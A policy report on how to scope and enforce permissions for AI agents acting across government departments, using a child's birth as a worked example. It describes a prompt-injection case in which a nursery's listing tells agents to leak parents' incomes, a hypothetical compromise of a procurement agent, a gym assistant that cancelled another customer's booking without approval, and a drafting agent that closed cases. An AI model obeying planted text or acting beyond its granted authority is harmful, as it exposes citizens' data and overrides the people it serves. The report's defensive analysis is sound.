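# Permissions for AI agents that act across government departments

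## Why one request needs permissions from several departments

Governments divide their work and records among many bodies. A population register keeps names and births, a tax authority keeps incomes, and a municipality runs nurseries, each under its own laws and with its own database. In this report, a department is any public body that holds its own data or legal powers, and a citizen is anyone who uses a public service, whatever their nationality. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and uses other systems to complete a task. When a citizen asks an agent to settle a matter that involves several departments, somebody must decide which records the agent may read at each one and what it may do there, and somebody must be able to check afterwards that it kept to those limits.

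Agents of this kind already exist. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) cites Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat interface, and Abu Dhabi's TAMM, which is building conversational access to procedures that cross agencies. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, whose members come from governments in different parts of the world, believes the systems' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them (*Governing with agentic AI*, 2026).

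### The birth of a child

Suppose a parent asks an agent to handle everything that follows the birth of a child. Citizens tend to think in terms of events like this rather than departments. Parazzoli and Monge, in the copy of their essay on Apolitical, also use a new baby to show why someone might want a single agent to route requests. Suppose the parent's request involves four departments, each offering 25 operations that a program can call. The task needs seven of those 100 operations.

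| Department | Operations the task needs | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population register | Read the parents' identity records; register the child's name | 2 | 23 |
| Tax authority | Read both parents' income for last year | 1 | 24 |
| Benefits agency | Submit a benefit claim; read its status | 2 | 23 |
| Municipality | Read the available childcare places; apply for one | 2 | 23 |
| Total | | 7 | 93 |

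An agent with full access to all four departments therefore has 93 permissions it does not need, which are its excess authority. They might let it change a stranger's address, amend a tax return, withdraw someone's benefit claim or take another child off a waiting list.

The count of 93 understates the problem because it doesn't account for whose records each permission covers, for which years, or how long the permission lasts. "Read income" is one operation, but without further limits it opens the records of every taxpayer for every year on file, when the task needs only two people's records for one year. The seven permissions can also last for different lengths of time. The agent needs the income figures for a few seconds while it fills in the claim, but it may have to read the claim's status for weeks, until the benefits agency decides.

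A scope defines exactly which data or action a permission covers, about whom, for what purpose and until when. A narrow scope for the income records could read as follows.

- Data: total taxable income for last year, as one figure per parent. Employers, deductions, bank details and earlier years stay closed.
- Persons: the two parents on this child's birth record, and nobody else.
- Purpose: filling in the benefit claim for this child. The agent may not use the figures in the childcare application or keep them afterwards.
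- Expiry: the moment the agent submits the claim, or 24 hours after the grant, whichever comes first.

Even this scope leaves a difficulty open, since one parent made the request and the records concern two.

Most permissions in use today are much less specific. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found that ordinary scopes, with names like "files.read", don't specify the task's purpose, the permitted recipients or that access ends when the task is complete. Newer standards let a system attach more detail, but the reviewers consider it harder to translate a request into those details. A citizen who writes "sort out everything for the baby" has stated a goal, and the model infers from it a series of operations that nobody has written down in a form a computer can check.

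### Who is acting, and what they may do

An agent must pass two checks before it can access a record. Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation determines what that actor may do. The population register authenticates the agent by confirming that the request comes from this agent, working for this parent. It authorises the request by deciding that this agent may register this child's name. Surapani and colleagues add that a model's choice to call an operation never authorises that operation. A separate system has to allow or refuse each step the model proposes.

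An incident at an Australian gym shows what happens without the second check. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, recounted from a news report that an AI assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes more of the original story. The user was fourth in line for a class and asked whether it was possible to move to the top. The agent tried cancelling the first person's reservation, "and it actually went through". The agent told the user that the system had no authorisation check on cancelling other people's reservations, which is weaker evidence than an inspection of the booking system would be. The case is still closely parallel to a childcare waiting list, since permission to cancel a reservation is safe only where the system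 also checks whose reservation it is.

The principal is the person or body an agent acts for, in this case the parent. Computer scientists often use the word more broadly. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) applies it to any entity in a computer system that receives authorisations, which would include the agent too.

An agent shows what it is allowed to do by presenting a token, a digitally protected data object that works much like a ticket. The most basic credential that Surapani and colleagues examine is a fixed secret key. Anyone who holds the key can use it, so a department cannot tell the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over. Better designs also tie the token to a key that only the right agent controls. The department then knows that the right agent is asking, but not whether the parent wanted this particular step.

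The standard rule for how much a token should allow is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in the same 1975 paper, writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error and leave investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a permission. In one of their examples, an airline's reservations clerk might cancel bookings only for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk might also print the passenger list, but only for the flights in that clerk's charge. Like the scope for the parents' income, these permissions limit whose records can be used as well as what can be done with them.

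Security agencies now apply the principle of least privilege to AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads incomes and files benefit claims falls outside that advice, however narrow its permissions. A government that wants such an agent has to argue that it can reduce the risk enough, and that argument would have to start with least privilege. Whether anyone can hold an agent to least privilege in practice is a separate question.

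### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm while staying within its permissions, if someone else gets it to use them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

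The compiler had permission to write to the billing file even though the customer did not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to mark which one it was using for each file. The code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when engineers later added the permission to write in the directory. They tried a patch that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a design in which the customer gives the compiler a single object that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no such object to give.

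An agent that handles a birth has many more sources of authority than the compiler had, because it acts for one parent and uses permissions at four departments. It also reads text by people who have no authority over it. Suppose the municipality's list of childcare places includes descriptions that the nurseries write themselves, and one nursery has added a line telling AI agents to paste the parents' income into the application form. If the agent follows that line, the nursery gets income figures from tax records it has no permission to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Surapani and colleagues class it as a form of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority.

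The leak in this example used only permissions from the list of seven. The agent was allowed to read the income and to send an application, and the harm came from combining the two. The purpose limit in the scope forbids this combination, but it works only if some system enforces it. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main gaps in current methods are limits on such combinations and enforcement at the moment an agent acts. If the agent had access to all 100 operations, the same planted line could do far more harm, such as making the agent redirect a benefit payment. Least privilege therefore reduces what a confused agent can do, but it does not prevent the confusion.

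Hardy's problem could be fixed, but the newer version may not be fixable. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model cannot keep instructions strictly apart from data, as a database can, because it receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. If the agent works across departments, the attacker would have the combined powers that all of them have granted it. Filters and training can make attacks harder, but David C thinks a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

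The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued by six agencies, describes a hypothetical case of this sort. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's usual work, so nobody notices for some time. In a government, the payments might sit in one department and the compromised tool in another, so each would have only part of the record.

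### Reading, acting and signing

Four of the seven operations only read information: the identity records, the incomes, the claim's status and the list of childcare places. The other three act, meaning they change something at a department: registering the name, submitting the claim and applying for a place. Approving or signing goes a step further because it binds somebody. The parent signs to declare that the facts in the claim are true, and an official at the benefits agency approves the award of money. An agent might prepare the declaration and the award without having the power to sign or approve them.

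Reading is usually the safest of these, but it can still cause harm because no one can take back a disclosure. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that agents be "read-only by default" and gain the ability to edit or send only for the step that requires it. It also recommends that a person confirm before an agent publishes, approves, spends or updates records, unless the effect is demonstrably small and easy to reverse. Registering a name would need confirmation under that rule, and so would the claim.

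Drafting and acting can be hard to tell apart in real software. In one of the Government of Canada's case studies, an agent was supposed only to draft replies to people who had contacted a public service, but certain reply actions in the ticketing system automatically marked a case as closed. During a busy period the agent began to trigger closures, and some clients received incomplete service. Whoever writes the scope has to know what each operation triggers in the department's system, and the people who know that usually work in the department.

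Governments can automate much of a family benefit claim and still have parents approve it, as Portugal and Estonia do. In Portugal, a birth registration at the maternity hospital starts an eligibility check across several institutions, and the parents receive a text message with a proposed amount to accept. Estonia has had a similar arrangement since 2019, in which the state assembles the offer and the parent logs in to confirm it. Both systems run on fixed rules, as Parazzoli and Monge note in the Apolitical version. An AI agent that can use its own discretion raises new questions, such as who is liable if it files something wrong that the citizen never saw.

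*Designing for delegation*, a proposal from Ad Hoc, a contractor that designs government services, describes an agent that discovers while renewing a business licence that the owner has moved house. The owner can choose in advance whether the agent stops and leaves the address to them, fetches the new address from another agency but confirms before using it, or makes the change and finishes the renewal. The third option is the quickest, but it extends the agent's permission beyond renewing the licence to changing a record held elsewhere.

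### Whose agent it is

The parent's agent could belong to the government or to the parent. Parazzoli and Monge distinguish agents deployed "by" government from agents deployed "onto" it. In the first case, the government buys and hosts the agent, controls the flow of data and is responsible for the result. In the second, a citizen uses their own agent to deal with the government. Departments do not choose this agent, and they cannot see its instructions, audit its reasoning or tell whether what it submits is what the citizen intended.

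An agent ends up with excess authority for different reasons in the two cases. Officials decide what a government-run agent can access, so they would have granted the 93 unneeded permissions and could remove them. A citizen's agent may have no permissions of its own. If the parent lets it use their login, it can do everything the parent can do at each department, and the department sees its actions as the parent's. The agent can't reach every citizen's records this way, but it can do much more than the seven operations, and no record shows which of its actions the parent asked for.

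Parazzoli and Monge see a possible middle ground in which citizens use their own AI agents but prove their identity through a government system, and governments admit only certified agents through controlled gateways. They do not think a government can keep agents out for long by blocking them. Unrestricted access would not work either, because agents can file applications and appeals at machine speed while the government pays to process them. But a limit on the number of requests in effect decides who gets served, which the engineers who set it may never have intended.

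### Four positions

People who accept the principle of least privilege still disagree about who should set an agent's limits and who should enforce them. Most of their views fall into four groups.

- One shared platform: the government runs a common system with access to every department, and controls centrally what its agents do there.
- Strict separation: each department keeps its data and powers to itself, and no single agent may work across all of them.
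- A check by each department: an agent may carry a request from one department to the next, but each one decides under its own rules whether to answer.
- A limited mandate from the citizen: the parent gives the agent a recorded permission with a stated scope, and the departments act on it within those limits.

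## The case for one platform with access to every department

When departments cannot read each other's records, citizens have to pass information between them. A parent downloads proof of income from the tax authority, uploads it to the benefits agency, then types the same names and dates into the municipality's childcare form. Supporters of a shared platform think the state should transfer this information itself, since it already holds most of what it asks for. Abu Dhabi's residents now open one app to find government services. Wesam Lootah, who heads digital government at the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that they once had to visit government centres or search 80 websites and apps to find out which body provided a service.

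Many governments already package services around events such as a birth. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, object that each package covers only the cases its designers foresaw. In their example, a single mother who gives birth abroad, with insecure housing and urgent medical needs, would fall outside the standard package and have to find her own way between offices. Designing more packages by hand is expensive, and they report that even Estonia spent millions of euros on services for such events. An agent could instead assemble the services for each person. If a storm damaged someone's house, they would tell the agent, and it would file the insurance claim, apply for relief money and schedule the inspections.

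When departments keep separate databases, they can also miss people who need help. The population register shows a new child and the tax records show that the parents' income has fallen, but the benefits agency sees neither until the parents apply. Ilves and colleagues want agents to tell citizens about programmes they probably qualify for. An agent confined to one department can fill in that department's form, but it can't tell whether the family received everything it was entitled to. Separate databases can hide fraud and error too, for instance when an agency keeps paying someone whose death another department has recorded.

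### How the platform handles a request

A central platform would deal with the parent's request in four steps.

1. The parent logs in with an identity that all the departments share. The platform can then match the parent's entry in the population register with the same person's tax record.
2. The platform gives the agent a role, which is a named set of operations that the agent may call. A "birth of a child" role would contain the seven operations in the example and leave out the other 93.
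3. Each time the agent proposes an operation, the platform checks it against the role and against any further limits on persons, purpose and time.
4. If the operation passes, the platform sends it to the department through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The department confirms that the account is genuine and answers.

The people who run the platform therefore decide what an agent may do, because they write the roles and the limits. The department makes only one decision, when it opens the service account. That account needs very broad access. Any parent might ask for help with a claim, so the platform's account at the tax authority must be able to read any parent's income. The tax authority can tell that a request came from the platform, but it has to trust the platform about whether a parent asked for it.

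A department that joins the platform mainly gives up the power to judge each use of its records, though it may keep its database and its legal responsibility for them. It may also have to adopt the platform's data formats. Unless the platform passes on the details, the department depends on someone else's logs to learn which citizen or agent was behind a request.

Some platforms also copy the records into a central store, while others leave them where they are and fetch what they need. Leaving them in place avoids creating one large file to steal, but it gives less protection against someone who takes over the platform, since the service accounts can still fetch the records one after another.

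### The birth of a child on a central platform

The birth role partly answers the complaint about excess authority. A platform can have access to every department without giving any one agent the same access. An agent with the birth role can perform seven operations, and the platform blocks all others. The platform team still has to add the scope's other limits and decide whether the second parent must agree before the agent reads that parent's income.

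A central platform has one real advantage over separate departments, which is that it handles the data moving between them. In the earlier example, a nursery planted a line telling agents to paste the parents' income into the childcare application. The tax authority would see a legitimate request for income, and the municipality would see an ordinary application. Only the platform handles both, so it is the natural place for a rule that income figures may go only to the benefits agency.

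However, if the platform's service accounts can call all 100 operations for every resident, the 93 unneeded permissions have only moved from the agent to the platform. A badly written role could grant them to the agent again.

The Emirates already run a service much like the example, without an AI agent. According to the UAE Government's *Mabrouk Ma Yak*, one request gets a newborn Emirati a birth certificate, a passport, an identity card, health insurance and an entry in the population register. The identity authority, the health and finance ministries, the postal service and several other bodies provide it together. The parents tell the hospital they want the service, then log in, enter the baby's name, upload a photo, choose how to receive the documents and pay. The father must be a UAE national with his wife listed in his family book, and he must apply within three months. The mother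 in Ilves and colleagues' example could not use the service. This supports their point about rigid packages, but the service also shows that departments can handle a common case together using fixed rules.

A related federal package gives an idea of how much such a system can bring together. *About the Bundle*, from the federal identity authority (ICP), says the package covers matters including marriage contracts, salaries, property data, housing support, pregnancy, vaccination dates and school places. The authority says it provides these services before anyone requests them.

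### What TAMM's agents complete

The emirate of Abu Dhabi has built the best-known working platform of this kind. TAMM started in 2018 and gives access to most of the emirate's services through one app and website. GovStack's *Digital Leaders Spotlight*, which uses figures that TAMM's developers supplied for 2022 and 2023, describes how it works. Residents log in with UAE Pass, a national digital identity. A shared system called AD Connect carries documents between departments through more than 900 software interfaces and works with "existing decentralized databases". TAMM thus centralises access, login and data exchange, while at least some records stay with the departments. The emirate also applies the once-only principle, under which a citizen should not have to give the state the same information twice. According to the UAE Government, AD Connect shares a document with other departments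 after the resident has submitted it once.

AutoGov, which the Department of Government Enablement (2025) launched in October 2025, is the feature closest to an independent agent. It renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine health appointments. Lootah said it detects when a licence is about to expire, checks that the holder is still eligible and coordinates with the departments concerned. Use is optional. Ruba Al Hassan, a director general at the same department, described renewing a car registration with it in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026): "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it."

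These tasks recur, the resident's circumstances have usually changed little, and the right outcome is seldom in doubt. A birth is harder to handle because it happens rarely, involves two adults and requires choices about names, benefits and childcare. The launch announcement explains what AutoGov does for residents but not which records it can read or who sets its limits.

The government's figures for the platform as a whole are much larger. Lootah said TAMM processes more than 17 million transactions a year for over 4.5 million people, and completes 96% of them autonomously. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) said AI resolves 95% of requests. An undated page from the department gives the same percentage for about a million messages in 630,000 conversations. That is fewer than two messages per conversation, so many of the conversations were probably simple questions. A better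 measure of finished work is the 1.9 million service cases that the department said conversational AI had completed by January 2026, although it did not say how many involved more than one department.

Lootah called the difficulty of joining more than 40 bodies "primarily organisational before it is technical". Apolitical's case study also treats agreement among the departments as the hardest part. Al Hassan recalled meetings of eight government groups that agreed on the goal before the talks began. Rashid attributes the progress partly to money and to the authority to make departments take part. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) describes an all-powerful royal family that can impose changes no democracy could copy. Abu Dhabi now wants to sell the model abroad (The National, *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide*, 2026), but buyers would get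 the software without the authority that made everyone use it.

That authority can also reach citizens through their health records. Licensed health facilities in the emirate must join a shared exchange called Malaffi unless exempt, and a facility that fails to join can lose its licence. Doctors can share records through the exchange without a patient's written consent. Rashid could not establish whether patients may refuse AI analysis of their records while still letting doctors use them for treatment.

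According to GovStack, TAMM lets one person authorise another to use services on their behalf, and choose which services and documents the authorisation covers and how long it lasts. A platform could apply the same limits to an AI agent, which suggests that the platform can have central access while the agent does only what the citizen has authorised.

### The Emirates' target for agentic AI

At a cabinet meeting in 2026, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a broader federal goal of having agentic AI run 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt it. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a policy of collecting data once and using it across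 federal and local bodies and the private sector.

The first four agents are more modest than the target. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* lists agents for procurement, tax audits, "customer happiness" and technical support. The office describes them mostly as help for staff. The customer happiness agent, for example, finds information for employees who answer the public. None of the four takes a citizen's request through several departments. Al Hammadi reports in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that officials were still working on the technology and data infrastructure for the change.

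The target shows that a government is committed to the idea, but not yet that the design works. It also gives officials a reason to hurry, because a minister judged on speed of adoption has little incentive to delay an agent while staff reduce its permissions.

### The American order on information silos

In the United States, the argument has been more about fraud than service. *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which President Trump signed on 20 March 2025, is directed against data silos, meaning databases that other departments cannot freely read. It requires the heads of federal agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, data, software systems", and to allow agencies to share and consolidate their records. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that prevented this. The order also requires "unfettered access" to data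 from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by third parties. These instructions apply only as far as existing law permits.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) blames decades of restricted access to information for duplicated work, unnoticed overpayments and unchecked fraud. The government reported an estimated $236 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2023, and 74% of the errors were overpayments, some of them to people who had died. Keeping death records in a separate database can prevent an agency from checking them. But the total also includes recordkeeping errors, and the fact sheet doesn't estimate how much of it wider access would have prevented.

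The order is extremely broad compared with the narrow scope for the parents' income. It covers all unclassified records about anyone, to find waste, fraud and abuse, and has no expiry date. *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make the order a statute. Critics at POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, contend that the order serves deportation at the expense of privacy.

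The order grants access to officials and does not mention AI agents or services for citizens. It therefore supports only the part of the case for a central platform that concerns finding improper payments. Citizen services need different permissions, because an agent helping with a birth needs many kinds of records about one family, while an investigator looking for improper payments needs a few kinds of records about everybody. A government could build the services without giving investigators this access, although a platform with broad service accounts would make both possible.

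### What the "Agentic State" papers support

Ilves and colleagues make perhaps the fullest argument for joined-up services, and Luukas Ilves spoke at the Emirates' retreat on agentic AI. They don't necessarily support unlimited central access, but they want agents to have real-time access to "vast, diverse data pools" and standard identifiers so that an agent can recognise the same person or company across systems. They also suggest that public agents might keep an up-to-date model of each citizen's eligibility, with that citizen's consent.

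Their rules for access are much narrower. They want privacy and purpose limits to apply to individual fields and rows instead of whole datasets, and they want a policy to evaluate "each specific query and use case". One business practice they describe is to run a calculation where the data sits and return only the result. In GovInsider's *Agentic state vision requires an ecosystem-wide approach to data innovation and stewardship*, contributor Manuel Kilian said that an agent may only need to know whether a figure is above or below a threshold. In the birth example, the tax authority could answer "below the limit" without disclosing the parents' incomes.

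Ilves and Kilian also expect agents to cope with messy records and work around inefficient systems without perfect data integration. If they are right, a government has less reason to merge its databases before it uses agents. Their paper supports a single point of contact for citizens but leaves open whether a central team or each department should evaluate the queries. They have since led a longer paper with more than 20 other contributors, which ComplexDiscovery describes as a twelve-layer framework for putting agents into public administration.

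### One system to secure

Defenders of a central platform respond to concerns about its broad access by arguing that if forty departments each run their own gateway, forty teams must find and fix the same flaw, and some will be slow. The Department of Government Enablement says more than 40 bodies in Abu Dhabi rely on platforms it manages centrally, with common protection against cyberattacks. Zawya reported in 2022 that developers build a component of TAMM once, use it for many departments and update a service with one click. In its entry for a UN-backed prize, ITU's *TAMM AI Assistant*, the department says it also has tools to monitor its AI models.

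A central platform can expose fewer departments on average than separate systems, even if one break-in exposes them all. Suppose each of 40 departments has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its own records. On average, 0.8 departments are exposed per year. If a break-in at the central platform exposes all 40 at once, the average is the same when the platform's own chance is 2%. If the platform's team is better than a typical department's and keeps that chance below 2%, the average is lower.

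The calculation leaves out two things. A thief can do more damage by linking records, such as a family's income, address and medical history, than by using each one separately. And the departments' own systems usually remain in use behind the platform, so the platform's risk adds to theirs unless the central team takes over those systems too, as Abu Dhabi's has partly done.

A quick central fix also depends on the flaw being fixable, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection is. A central team can respond by giving each agent a narrow role, but the protection then comes from the narrow role, which a department could also impose on agents that access its systems.

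## The case for keeping departments' data and powers apart

A narrow role limits what an agent may do, but the platform it runs on can still reach every department. Supporters of strict separation don't want the platform to have that reach. They want no agent to work across departments, so a parent or an official would have to take the case from one department to the next. This is slower, but they think some of the barriers between departments protect people.

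### Deliberate and accidental silos

Many data silos protect nobody. Two departments may have bought incompatible software decades ago, or a department's leaders may refuse to share records because they would lose influence. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a review of British AI pilots, describes procurement constraints, data that was not ready to use and departments repeating each other's work. A government can remove obstacles like these without giving up any safeguard.

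A rough test of whether a silo is deliberate is who could open it. If the barrier is old technology, money and engineers can overcome it, and if it is a reluctant department head, a minister can overrule them. But if opening a database would take a new law, a legislature probably wanted it closed. In the 1960s, for example, American officials proposed a National Data Center to bring federal statistics together. Members of Congress feared it would become a file on every citizen and held hearings, and the government never built it.

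### Data collected for one purpose

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. Parents tell the tax authority what they earn because the law compels them to. Legislators granted that power in order to raise taxes, and might have refused it if every other department could use the answers. People also have a reason to be less honest when they don't know who will see their answers. A mother who fears that the birth register is used for immigration checks may put off registering her baby, which leaves the register incomplete and the child without documents.

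This argument doesn't strictly require separate databases, because a platform could attach a purpose to every record and refuse all other uses, as the scope for the parents' income did. But separation means a second party has to agree to any new use. A central team can permit a new use on a platform by changing a setting, whereas with separate systems the tax authority's own staff must act before anyone else gets its data.

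Purpose limitation depends on how broadly officials describe a purpose, since "administering public services" would cover almost anything. Assessing a benefit claim is a different purpose from collecting tax, yet many parents would be glad for the benefits agency to get their income figure directly from the tax authority. The rule therefore supports a separate decision about each new use of the data, rather than a ban on sharing.

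### The census judgment of 1983

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave keeping departments' data apart a constitutional basis. The law for West Germany's planned 1983 census also let municipalities use the answers to correct their population registers and let officials pass data to other authorities. On 15 December 1983, the court upheld most of the law but struck down those transfers.

The court reasoned that computers let the state store personal data without limit, retrieve it in seconds and combine separate collections into a nearly complete picture of someone, which that person cannot check. No piece of data is trivial, because its sensitivity depends on what officials can link it to. People who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may also stop doing things that could attract attention, such as joining a protest, which harms democracy as well as the individual. The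 court derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. Under this right, people may in principle decide for themselves who discloses and uses their data. A legislature can restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but only through a clear and proportionate law that states the purpose.

German lawyers connect the judgment with the separation of informational powers. Just as the ordinary separation of powers stops any one branch from controlling everything, this principle stops the state from acting as a single body that knows everything any of its offices knows. The census law mixed statistics with enforcement because a person's answer to the national count could lead a municipality to act against them.

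The court worried mainly about personal data accumulating, so its reasoning affects some agents much more than others. An agent that fetches one income figure and then deletes it adds little to anyone's profile, but one that keeps every family's identity records, income, benefits and childcare applications builds the kind of picture the court described. Ilves and colleagues suggest an up-to-date model of each citizen's eligibility, which would come close to this, although they would ask for consent.

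The judgment has not kept German registers entirely apart. A 2021 law makes the tax identification number a common identifier across dozens of them, despite critics' objections that this is incompatible with the judgment.

### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. She rejected definitions of privacy as secrecy or as control over one's data. Describing a flow requires naming the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the condition under which it passes, such as confidentiality, and a change to any of these can break the norms.

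Suppose a new mother tells her midwife that she is depressed. If the midwife tells the mother's doctor, the information stays within medical care and serves its aims. But if it reaches the benefits agency, it can be used by an office that decides about money. The mother might have kept quiet had she expected this. An agent with access to both departments could pass the information on while trying to help, for instance to support a claim for extra assistance.

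For Nissenbaum, a data flow that breaks established norms needs a justification, which can be that it serves the setting's aims and wider moral values better than the old practice did. This makes the theory more flexible than a ban but harder to turn into rules. Few people have settled expectations about what data an AI agent should carry between offices, and people may disagree about which norms apply.

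The boundaries between settings also differ from those between departments. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, collects income tax and pays Child Benefit, so an income figure can move from taxation to welfare without leaving the department. A hospital and a public health insurer may be separate bodies in much the same setting. Keeping departments apart would allow some flows that are questionable under Nissenbaum's theory and block others that are acceptable under it.

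### Containing a breach or an error

One argument for separation is that a break-in or a recording mistake in one department should not automatically affect the others. If a clerk wrongly records a parent as dead, a joined-up system may stop the parent's benefits, health cover and childcare place within a day. With separate systems, the damage spreads more slowly, so the parent has time to object. But separation can also make errors last longer, because even after the original record is corrected, every department that copied it has to correct its own version.

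A recent attack in Britain shows how hard it is to find evidence that separation contains a breach. On 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an attempt to get into its systems. The DWP's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) reported that the department had taken some services offline as a precaution and that regular payments would continue. According to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026), the department found no evidence that personal details had been compromised, and the prime minister's office saw no evidence that anyone had targeted other departments. One would expect the same findings whether separation had worked or the attacker had never tried to go further. A successful break-in at the DWP could also harm millions of people even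 if it spread no further.

Attacks are becoming more frequent. *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that the government has called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high". More attacks make containment more valuable, but they also make it more dangerous to leave dozens of departments to secure their own systems, as the platform's supporters argue.

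Containment fails if one agent has a login at every department, because whoever takes over the agent can reach every database, even if the databases sit in different buildings under different managers. A government that wants containment has to separate the agents as well as the databases.

### What the US Privacy Act allows

The United States wrote several of these ideas into the Privacy Act of 1974. Under the official text on GovInfo, no agency may disclose a person's record to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written request or prior written consent, subject to thirteen exceptions. The Act binds only federal agencies, so an American birth, which a state registers, would fall partly outside it. If all four departments in the example were federal, the benefits agency's agent could try these routes to the parents' incomes.

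| Route | Condition | Effect on the agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person in the record asks or agrees in writing | Each parent has to agree for their own record |
| Routine use | The use is compatible with the purpose of collection, and the agency has published it | Neither parent has to agree if a published notice covers benefit claims |
| Internal need | An officer or employee of the agency that holds the record needs it for their duties | No access, because the agent works for a different agency |
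| Law enforcement | The head of the other agency asks in writing, naming the part of the record and the activity | No access, because a benefit claim is not law enforcement |

The exception for routine use matters most because it can make consent unnecessary. An agency has to publish each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating the categories of users and the purpose. It must give the public at least 30 days to comment on a new one. The tax authority would therefore write the exception to its own duty of confidentiality. The Act requires the purpose of a routine use to be "compatible" with the purpose for which the data was collected, but doesn't say how close the two must be. A notice might let the benefits agency receive only one income figure per applicant, or it might cover any software that helps people obtain public services.

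The Act's definitions leave other gaps. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so a parent on a temporary visa could not rely on it. It also covers only a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by name or another identifier. ACUS's *Privacy Act Overview* (2025) cites a 1996 appeal court decision, *Henke*, under which an agency must actually search by name, not just be able to. An agent could therefore bring a database under the Act. If staff have always searched a collection of letters by date, the ban on disclosure may not apply to it, but it may start to apply once an agent routinely searches those letters for particular parents.

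Another provision conflicts with the once-only principle. The Act requires agencies to collect information directly from the person concerned, as far as practicable, when it could lead to an adverse decision about their benefits. A parent who supplies the income figure knows what the agency has received and can explain that they or the other parent has since lost a job. An agent that fetches last year's figure might miss the job loss. The Act also requires agencies to log most disclosures, which helps people find out later where their records went.

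### Agreements before computers compare records

Congress added rules on data matching in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. A matching programme compares records by computer, for example to check whether people qualify for a federal benefit or to recover money from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* explains that the agencies must first sign a written agreement setting out the legal authority, the justification, the expected results and the records involved. Each participating agency has a Data Integrity Board, made up of its own senior officials, that reviews and approves the agreements. Before an agency cuts or refuses a benefit because of a match, it generally has to verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it. Later cases of wrongful debt notices showed the importance of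 this protection.

It isn't clear that these rules would cover the birth agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* distinguishes classic matching, which compares whole sets of records, from front-end verification, which checks a person's details when they apply. The agent's query looks more like the second method, and the Act's definition includes applicants. But the definition also refers to comparing two or more automated systems of records. An agent that copies one income figure into an empty form has arguably compared nothing, although the benefits agency might make a comparison when it checks the claim against its own files. Nextgov's *GAO* (2014) reported that Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditors found official guidance had left agencies confused about which kinds of matching the Act covered, and an agent makes that question harder.

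If the rules do apply, they conflict with one of the main attractions of agents. Ilves and colleagues want an agent to assemble services for a family whose situation nobody foresaw, but a matching agreement describes the comparison in advance. An agent could follow an existing agreement between the tax authority and the benefits agency. If it found that hospital records would also help the claim, it would have to stop until officials had negotiated a new agreement.

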